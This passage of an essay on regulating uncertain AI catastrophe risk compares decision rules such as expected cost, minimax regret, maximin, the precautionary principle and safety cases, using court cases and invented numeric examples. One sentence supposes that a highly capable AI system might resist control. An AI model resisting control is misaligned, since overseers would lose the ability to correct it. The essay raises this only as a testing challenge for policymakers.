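Tobacco is the precedent least like AI in the evidence available. By the late 1950s, Jerome Cornfield and his colleagues had data on thousands of deaths and could calculate how strong a hidden cause would have to be to explain the link between smoking and lung cancer. Nobody can do that for an AI catastrophe, so a sceptic who asks for more evidence today has a better case than the cigarette companies did. Climate in 1990 is closer, because much of the argument was about the future, but climate scientists had a physical theory they could test against records. If AI progress is fast, the closest match is a pandemic, and waiting for good data could be the most dangerous option.

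AI companies also behave differently from cigarette makers, who denied in public what many of them believed in private. Several leading AI companies say in public that their technology could be catastrophic, and Anthropic said so to its investors. They still gain from every month without strict rules, and a company can also delay by announcing the risk and then setting its own threshold for acting on it. A search for secret files admitting a danger that the company denies would miss this kind of misconduct.

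### Looking for false alarms

Tobacco and climate are also alike in that the warnings were right. Historians write books about ignored warnings that came true, but few people read about warnings that deserved to be ignored, so a list of famous cases makes acting early look nearly always wise. People remember one exception, the swine flu programme of 1976, mainly because the vaccine harmed some of those who received it.

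Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner tried to correct for this in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007). They searched the literature, interviewed experts, and found 88 cases in which somebody had claimed that a government regulated a danger that was minor or didn't exist. They accepted only four as false alarms, which were swine flu, saccharin, food irradiation as a danger to consumers, and a blight of American maize. The rest included dangers that turned out to be real, dangers that scientists were still arguing about, and supposed dangers that no government had regulated. They concluded that the fear of false alarms is not a reasonable argument against precaution.

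The study is good evidence that people who complain about over-regulation often choose bad examples. It can't show how often precautions are unnecessary, because its 88 cases are a sample of complaints, not of precautions. Suppose governments adopted 500 precautionary rules, and 100 of them restricted something harmless. If critics complained about only four of those and about 84 justified rules, a study like this one would find four false alarms in 88 cases, even though a fifth of the rules were mistakes.

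It is also much harder to show that something is harmless than that it is harmful, so a false alarm can stay among the undecided cases for decades. Critics of precaution have the burden of proof, so a case counts as a false alarm only once they have shown that there was no harm. Hansen and colleagues had a reason for this standard, since nobody should call a rule mistaken while the science is unsettled. But they can't treat the small number of confirmed false alarms as proof that false alarms are rare.

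The most harmful false alarms may be the ones whose harm nobody can see. The United States required warning labels on products containing saccharin after rats developed bladder tumours, and dropped the requirement in 2000 once scientists understood why the tumours didn't carry over to people. The sweetener stayed on sale throughout, so researchers could keep studying it and consumers lost little. If a government instead stops a technology before anyone builds it, nobody finds out which medicines or inventions it would have produced. A mistaken worldwide halt to AI development would have this problem, while a mistaken law like SB 53 would be much more like the saccharin label. The four cases provide almost no evidence about how often people wrongly stop a technology this early.

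## Rules for acting on an uncertain catastrophe

A government that can't wait for proof still needs a way to decide. Philosophers, judges and engineers have proposed several rules, which are easiest to compare when applied to the same invented case.

Suppose a new technology might cause a disaster that would do $1 trillion of damage, including a money value for any deaths. The government's advisers put the chance at anything from 0.1% to 20%. The government can do nothing or choose one of three measures.

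| Measure | Cost | Share of the risk it removes | Better than doing nothing above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting rule | $50 million | 10% | 0.05% |
| Testing programme | $10 billion | 50% | 2% |
| Ban | $300 billion | all of it | 30% |

### Expected cost

The simplest rule is to add each measure's cost to the expected loss that would remain after it, and choose the measure with the lowest total. The last column above gives the action thresholds, and this table gives the totals in billions of dollars.

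| | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 | 10 | 50 | 200 |
| Reporting rule | 0.95 | 9.05 | 45.05 | 180.05 |
| Testing programme | 10.5 | 15 | 35 | 110 |
| Ban | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 |

Reporting is the best choice up to a credence of about 2.5%, and testing is best from there to 58%. The rule has a large practical advantage: advisers who say 5% and 20% don't need to settle their disagreement, because both should want the testing programme. But advisers who say 1% and 5% fall on either side of the 2.5% threshold, so they have to settle theirs, and nobody can check either number. A big enough imagined loss can also dominate the decision however small its probability, as in Pascal's mugging.

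### When waiting is right

A government should sometimes wait even when its credence is above the threshold. Suppose it puts the risk of disaster at 5% because it sees a 20% chance that the technology is dangerous, in which case the risk is 20%, and an 80% chance that it is fairly safe, in which case the risk is 1.25%. A two-year study will reveal which. Waiting for the results lets the government avoid paying for testing if the technology turns out to be fairly safe. But if the disaster could come before the results, waiting amounts to doing nothing. The table gives expected costs in billions, leaving out the reporting rule.

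| | Results come before the danger | Results come too late |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the study | 32 | 50 |
| Start testing, with no way to stop | 35 | 35 |
| Start testing, and stop after two years if the study is reassuring | 33.6 | 35 |

If the government can't stop the programme once it has started, waiting is better only if there is at least an 83% chance that the results will come in time. If it pays for the programme in ten equal yearly instalments and can stop after two, that figure rises to about 90%. So the case for waiting is weaker when a precaution is easier to undo.

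Two American court cases show both situations. One concerned benzene, a chemical that causes leukaemia. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had banned skin contact with it, although nobody was sure that it passes through skin. An expert testified that a simple test could settle the question, and an appeals court held that OSHA had to get the answer before making an established industry change its methods. The U.S. Supreme Court thought the appeals court might be right but overturned the ban for a different reason.

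The other case was about lead in petrol, where no quick test existed. Everyone breathed some lead, so researchers had no unexposed group to compare with. People also took in lead from food and old paint, the feared effects might take a lifetime to appear, and deliberately giving people more lead would have been wrong. In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit concluded that "awaiting certainty will often allow for only reactive, not preventive, regulation".

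A company can test within weeks whether an AI model gives useful advice on making a weapon. It is harder to test whether a much more capable system would resist control, and the decisive evidence might arrive at the same time as the danger. Someone who wants to wait for more evidence should therefore be able to name the study they are waiting for, when it will finish, and which result would change their mind.

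### What the two courts required

The law in the Ethyl case let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) control a fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger" public health. The EPA ordered refiners to cut the lead in petrol to an average of half a gram per gallon over five years. Manufacturers replied that the agency needed proof that harm had occurred, or at least that it was probable. They won at first. According to an article reprinted in the Congressional Record (1975), the court set the limits aside because the EPA hadn't provided "definite proof" that lead from petrol had made a substantial part of the population ill.

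The full court reheard the case and upheld the limits by five votes to four. Judge J. Skelly Wright wrote that a hurricane can endanger a town even if the town escapes unharmed. He treated danger as a combination of probability and severity, so a small chance of a great harm can count as much as a large chance of a small one. The EPA didn't have to provide "rigorous step-by-step proof of cause and effect", but it couldn't act on "hunches or wild guesses". Wright noted that the agency had chosen a gradual reduction rather than a ban.

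In the benzene case, OSHA had also cut the limit for workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. It presumed that no amount of a cancer-causing chemical was safe unless industry could clearly prove otherwise, and it set the limit as low as companies could manage. The U.S. Supreme Court struck this down in 1980. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote in the lead opinion that "safe" doesn't mean "risk-free", and that OSHA first had to find a "significant risk". He wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water clearly wouldn't be significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from breathing petrol vapour significant.

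Stevens wrote that OSHA had to show that a significant risk was more likely than not, a standard far short of scientific certainty. Only two other justices joined that part of his opinion. *Safety Law—Occupational Safety and Health—The Benzene Case* reports that he had told one side's lawyer at the hearing, "If you win this case, somebody may die as a result."

OSHA might have met this standard with its opponents' own figures. An industry witness estimated that the old limit would cause at most two deaths every six years among 30,000 workers. Over a 45-year career, that is a risk of about 1 in 2,000, which is not far from Stevens's example of a significant risk. But OSHA rejected the estimate and said that nobody could calculate the benefits precisely. It adopted the same 1 ppm limit in 1987, this time with its own estimates of the risk.

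The two rulings are more compatible than they look. Both courts required a significant risk but not proof of harm. The EPA had argued that the risk it regulated was significant, while OSHA had presumed it. An agency regulating AI under the benzene standard would have to show that there is probably a significant chance of catastrophe, but not that a catastrophe is probable, which is much harder.

Even this standard can give the wrong answer when the evidence is thin. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the risk is 20%, and a 70% chance that it is 0.1%. The risk is probably tiny, so an agency that regards 0.1% as insignificant would not meet the standard. But the overall chance of disaster is about 6%, well above the level at which the testing programme is worth its cost.

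### The precautionary principle

OSHA's presumption resembles the strong form of the precautionary principle. The weak form, which governments adopted at Rio in 1992, only rules out a lack of certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. A group of environmentalists, scientists and officials went further in the Wingspread Statement of 1998, calling for precautions whenever an activity "raises threats of harm" and putting the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. The Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* points out that the strong form isn't limited to serious or irreversible damage.

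The strong form is attractive because a company that profits from a technology usually knows the most about it and has little reason to look for its dangers. But Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that it "leads in no direction at all", because precautions carry risks too. A ban on the invented technology might block a treatment that would have saved many lives, so a government that took the strong form literally would have to prove the ban harmless before imposing it, which would leave it unable to either ban the technology or allow it.

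Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they look at only some of the risks. They notice losses more than missed gains, trust nature too much, focus on dangers that come easily to mind, and neglect both probabilities and side effects. He accepts that even a low risk can justify regulation, much as a small chance of fire justifies insurance. In *The Precautionary Principle as a Basis for Decision Making* (2005), he argues for weighing costs against benefits instead.

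What replaced lead in petrol is a good example of his point. According to McGarity (2019), in *MTBE*, the oil industry's preferred substitute was MTBE, which made exhaust cleaner but leaked from tens of thousands of underground tanks and polluted groundwater. Congress had foreseen part of this problem. Before prohibiting an additive, the EPA had to find that the *emissions* from its likely replacement wouldn't be as dangerous. MTBE could have passed that check easily, because the trouble came from the tanks and not the exhaust. (Removing lead was still right. It just wasn't free of risk.)

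In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Daniel Steel defends the principle against the objection that it is either trivial in its weak form, because no reasonable person demands complete certainty, or self-contradictory in its strong form. The charge of triviality seems historically wrong. Ten years after Rio, Frank Luntz advised Republicans to call for acting "only with all the facts in hand", so the weak form was still worth stating.

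Steel's answer to the second half is proportionality, which has two parts, according to a review of *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*. Consistency means that a version of the principle can't recommend a precaution and also count against it. Efficiency means preferring cheaper precautions to more expensive ones. One version Steel favours calls for significant restrictions on any activity that could lead to catastrophe in a scientifically plausible way. In the invented case, spending $10 billion on tests wouldn't be a catastrophe, so the principle doesn't forbid the tests. The ban is consistent with the principle only if it couldn't plausibly cause a catastrophe itself, and it costs 30 times as much as the tests. The reporting rule restricts too little to satisfy the principle. The government would therefore probably choose testing.

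This largely answers the charge of contradiction. But the principle applies whenever there is a plausible route to disaster, regardless of its probability, so the government would get the same answer at 0.1% as at 20%. At 0.1%, the tests would cost about 20 times as much as the damage they could be expected to prevent. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* discusses this kind of conflict, in which a rule requires caution even when a cost-benefit analysis would not.

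### Worst cases and regret

Some defenders of precaution avoid probabilities altogether. Under the maximin rule, a government compares the worst outcome of each option and chooses the least bad. The worst outcome of the ban is a wasted $300 billion. The worst outcome of testing is spending $10 billion and having the disaster anyway, which is slightly worse than the disaster alone. A government following maximin would therefore choose the ban however unlikely it thought the disaster was, and would do nothing if a ban were impossible. This is a serious defect in the rule, because most real precautions only reduce a risk.

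The philosopher Stephen Gardiner limits maximin to cases where nothing is known about the probabilities, the precaution is sure to work and requires giving up very little, and every alternative might end in catastrophe. Steel replies that almost any rule would lead to the same choice in such easy cases, so Gardiner's version of maximin is little help in hard ones. No measure against AI risk comes close to meeting all of Gardiner's conditions.

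Minimax regret is more useful here. For each credence, the government calculates how far each option falls short of the best one, then chooses the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. If the true risk is 0.1%, the testing programme is $9.55 billion worse than the reporting rule. If it is 20%, the reporting rule is about $70 billion worse than testing. Doing nothing could be $90 billion worse than the best option, and the ban $299 billion worse. The government therefore chooses testing, and the advisers only have to agree on a range of credences.

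However, the result depends on the ends of that range. If the most worried adviser had said 4% instead of 20%, the method would have selected the reporting rule. A government that uses this method has to be strict about whose estimates count, or one person with an extreme opinion could determine the policy.

Another approach is to look for an action that makes sense at every credence in the range. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, propose this test for AI systems that judge people, such as job applicants. If the evidence supports only a range of values, they ask whether the proposed action is justified across the whole range. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, use a mathematical version, in which a bet is acceptable if it isn't expected to lose under the least favourable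 probability in a set.

The reporting rule passes because it saves a little even at 0.1%. The testing programme fails because at 0.1% it loses $9.5 billion compared with doing nothing. But if the programme already existed, a proposal to abolish it would also fail, because at 20% abolition would cost $90 billion. When the range of probabilities is wide, the test favours whatever is already in place, so the outcome depends largely on which policy is chosen as the default.

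Robust decision-making can also mean choosing an option that is acceptable at every credence, even if it isn't the best at any. If the government is willing to fall up to $10 billion short of the best option, only testing qualifies, whichever policy came first.

### Lohn's alternative to a single probability

A range still doesn't show why someone is unsure. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) illustrates the problem with a six-sided die. You have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so your "Belief" in rolling one is 1/6. Up to four sides could have stars, so the "Plausibility" is 4/6. If you guess from the sides you have seen, the probability is 1/3. The gap between Belief and Plausibility comes from the three sides you haven't seen.

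Andrew Lohn of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology argues that most of the uncertainty about AI catastrophe comes from ignorance of this sort. He suggests that experts give three numbers that add up to 100%: how certain they are that a catastrophe will happen, how certain they are that it won't, and how much they don't know. In practice, policymakers would still ask for a probability, but they would also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

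Two experts who give the same probability of catastrophe could differ greatly in how much they claim to know. One might assign 25% to evidence for catastrophe, 75% to evidence against it and 0% to what they don't know, while another assigns 0.1%, 0.3% and 99.6%. Lohn calculates the probability by dividing the first number by the sum of the first two, so both experts arrive at 25%. But the second expert admits to knowing almost nothing, and one good study might change their estimate completely. Lohn also shows that a worried group at 25% and a sceptical group at 0.1% could see equally strong evidence for catastrophe and differ only about the evidence against it and how much they don't know.

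Combining the experts' answers is difficult. Lohn imagines two experts, one 15% certain of catastrophe and the other 20%. If they don't know how to assign the remaining 85% and 80%, their combined Belief in catastrophe is 32%. If they instead assign the remainder to safety, it is 3% or 4.2%, depending on the formula. He acknowledges that the formulas can produce strange results and that the new numbers are as hard to obtain accurately as the old ones.

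A government also can't decide what to do from these figures alone. For the second expert, the Plausibility of catastrophe is 99.7% and the Plausibility of *no* catastrophe is 99.9%, so the first figure doesn't by itself indicate an emergency. Lohn expects that high Plausibility may lead to more aggressive policy. It shouldn't be the only reason for such policy, because when experts know very little, nearly everything is plausible, including harm from the policy. His questions seem most useful for deciding whether to fund research, because a government can learn more where experts admit to knowing less.

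### Limits in numbers

Engineers often fix an acceptable level of risk in advance. In aviation, a critical function such as flight control may fail no more than once in a billion hours. American nuclear regulators use a guideline of no more than one core-damaging accident per reactor in 10,000 years. A public limit applies equally to every company, and nobody can adjust it after seeing who has failed to meet it. If experts are right, AI is far from meeting such limits. Neil Thompson of MIT said that the 10% risks in his group's Delphi survey would be intolerable in aviation or nuclear power (MIT Sloan, *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI*, 2026).

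A fixed limit on risk is set without regard to the cost of complying. Suppose the government in the invented case tolerates a risk of up to 1%. At a credence of 0.1% or 1%, it does nothing, although the reporting rule would pay for itself. At 5%, the testing programme would still leave a risk of 2.5%, so the government has to impose the ban, which has more than eight times the expected cost of testing.

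Someone also has to measure the risk, and *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes doing so by certifying AI systems statistically. A public authority first sets an acceptable failure rate and the conditions in which the system must work. Testers then feed the system many slightly altered inputs and calculate an upper limit on its true failure rate, without needing to see inside it. The paper's example is a car's automatic emergency brake, which has to recognise pedestrians despite glare, a scratched lens or a noisy sensor.

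Under this proposal, the authority must choose the failure rate openly, whereas governments that set a speed limit accept some accidents only implicitly. But the proposal's example uses aviation's failure rate of one in a billion, which is very hard to demonstrate. Even with no failures, it would take about 4.6 billion independent trials to be 99% sure that the rate was that low. With the proposal's formula for limiting the error in an average, it would take more than two billion billion images.

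Levy and Perl also acknowledge that one of their assumptions often fails for language models, and that a certificate wouldn't cover deliberate attacks or conditions outside the tested range. An AI catastrophe would probably involve such an attack or such conditions. A certificate also can't show that the authority specified the right behaviour. The software involved in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, largely did what its designers had specified, and the design was the problem. The method could be valuable for certifying brakes, but it can't estimate p(doom).

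### Safety cases

A developer can also present a safety case instead of a single test result. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Regulators of nuclear plants and some other industries already require them. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) describes a related rule for the tools that engineers use to certify aviation software. If the setting changes, a tool's approval lapses unless the applicant shows that the new setting is equivalent. Zietsman wants similar rules for the documents that govern AI systems, and promotes his own framework for writing them.

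Safety cases put the burden of proof on developers, who can usually gather the evidence most easily. In the invented case, the technology would stay off the market until its makers had brought the risk below an agreed limit. This would work like a ban at first, but the makers could end it by producing evidence. The ban would be permanent if nobody could gather the evidence before building the system, which Yudkowsky and Soares believe is true of superintelligence.

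The greater practical danger is a safety case that is persuasive but wrong. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and 14 people died. The aircraft had a safety case, but an official review found that the people who prepared it had already assumed the aircraft was safe and had missed the fatal hazard. Aviation software rules partly guard against this by requiring evidence to pass review by someone other than the person who produced it.

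Companies may also learn to satisfy the checklist. Singh and colleagues show how a company could pass by combining two unacceptable models. Suppose a regulator requires 70% on each of two tests. One model scores 95% and 60%, and the other 60% and 95%, so both fail. If the company sends each question to one of them at random, it averages 77.5% on each test and passes without having improved either model. Mukundan and colleagues propose a "Validity Case" that also states what happens if the argument fails, such as narrower use of the system or a review of the decisions it affected. An AI safety case should do this too, because otherwise a company can continue as before when its argument fails.

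### If-then commitments

People who disagree about how likely an AI danger is can still agree on an if-then commitment to reduce the risk, which sets out what they would do if a particular sign appeared. Makers of AI medical devices in the United States can reach a similar agreement with the regulator, settling in advance which changes they may make and what results would require a new application.

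The warning sign has to appear early enough to leave time for a response. Suppose a dangerous ability doubles every four months and safeguards take a year to put in place. The ability will grow eightfold in that year, so the trigger has to be set at an eighth of the dangerous level. If a company tests only every six months, the ability could pass the trigger just after a test and go unnoticed for almost another six months, so the trigger should be at about one twenty-third of the dangerous level. But a trigger that low will also go off for many systems that would never have become dangerous.

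In the invented case, whether the government should wait for a warning sign before testing depends on how reliable the sign is and how likely a disaster is. Suppose the government promises to start testing if the sign appears. If a disaster is coming, there is an 80% chance that the sign will appear in time. If not, there is a 10% chance of a false alarm. At a 5% credence in disaster, the expected cost of waiting is about $31 billion, compared with $35 billion for testing immediately. At 20%, it is $122 billion, compared with $110 billion, so the government shouldn't wait. Even at 5%, waiting is better only if the chance of a timely warning is above about 65%.

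A company that sets its own threshold for action also has a reason to decide that the threshold hasn't been met. That decision can matter a lot when the evidence is borderline, as it was for Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research. It would help to have someone outside the company make the decision, and to state in advance what happens if the evidence is unclear.

### Where the rules agree

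| Rule | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof that disaster is more likely than not | nothing | nothing | nothing | nothing |
| Lowest expected cost | reporting | reporting | testing | testing |
| Lowest expected cost, with the trigger available | reporting | trigger | trigger | testing |
| Justified across the whole range, if the default is to do nothing | reporting | reporting | reporting | reporting |
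| Minimax regret across the range | testing | testing | testing | testing |
| Steel's proportionality | testing | testing | testing | testing |
| Maximin | ban | ban | ban | ban |
| Tolerable limit of 1% | nothing | nothing | ban | ban |

At credences of 5% and 20%, the government does nothing only under the rule that demands proof. It chooses the ban only under rules that ignore either the probability or the cost. Most of the other rules lead to reporting or testing, and they differ mainly in which of the two they select at low credences. The results in the table depend on the assumed costs. If testing cost $200 billion, for example, it would no longer be worthwhile at any credence in the range.

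### The case against lowering the bar

A low standard of evidence is easy to exploit. Sunstein gives the example of European farmers who appealed to precaution to keep out American competitors, who were more likely to grow genetically modified crops. Many possible dangers can also meet a low standard. Stevens pointed out that workplaces used thousands of suspected carcinogens, and OSHA's presumption would let the agency impose "enormous costs that might produce little, if any, discernible benefit".

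Claims of emergency are especially open to abuse, because saying there is no time to wait also discourages people from checking. In October 2002 President George W. Bush argued that the United States could not wait for final proof of the threat from Iraq. US forces invaded the following March and found none of the stockpiles of banned weapons he had warned about. His argument had the same form as a sound argument for precaution, but it lacked a reliable estimate of the danger and an honest account of the harm that acting on a false alarm would do.

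Honest officials also make mistakes when they hurry. OSHA can issue an emergency standard without the usual procedure if workers face "grave danger". It used this power for benzene in 1977, partly because of a new study of leukaemia at two factories in Ohio. The report it received gave the false impression that exposures there had generally been no higher than 15 parts per million, which made low levels look more dangerous than the study's evidence supported. A court blocked the standard two days before it was due to take effect.

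The cost of a precaution should include the risk that it will be abused. Suppose the testing programme has a 10% chance of turning into a permanent licensing system that protects the largest companies and does $100 billion of harm. Its expected cost then doubles to $20 billion, and the threshold for adopting it rises from 2% to 4%. That is a good reason to design the programme carefully, but anyone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 5% would still adopt it.

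### Matching the evidence to the measure

American law already requires more evidence for more disruptive measures. The Clean Air Act let the EPA reduce lead in petrol if it posed a danger, but required actual harm before the agency could start a nationwide programme with mandatory deadlines for every state. Justice Stevens wrote that OSHA could require air monitoring and medical tests even at exposures below the level it had shown to be risky, partly to check whether it had set the limit correctly. Rules for AI might use a similar scale.

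| Measure | Evidence that should be enough | Protection against a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports, audits, emergency planning | a plausible route to a very large harm | review after a few years |
| Required tests, gradual limits | a reasoned estimate that the risk is above the measure's threshold | outside review, and an end date unless legislators renew it |
| Emergency order | specific signs of a grave danger that is close | expiry within months, and quick access to a court |
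| Long ban | strong evidence of a high risk that milder measures can't reduce enough | stated conditions for lifting it |

The scale also includes how hard a step is to undo. A government can quickly repeal a reporting rule, but if it bans a field of research for twenty years, the researchers will have moved on. Similarly, a company that offers a model through its own servers can switch it off, but once it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), anyone can keep a copy. It should therefore have much stronger evidence of safety before publishing the weights.
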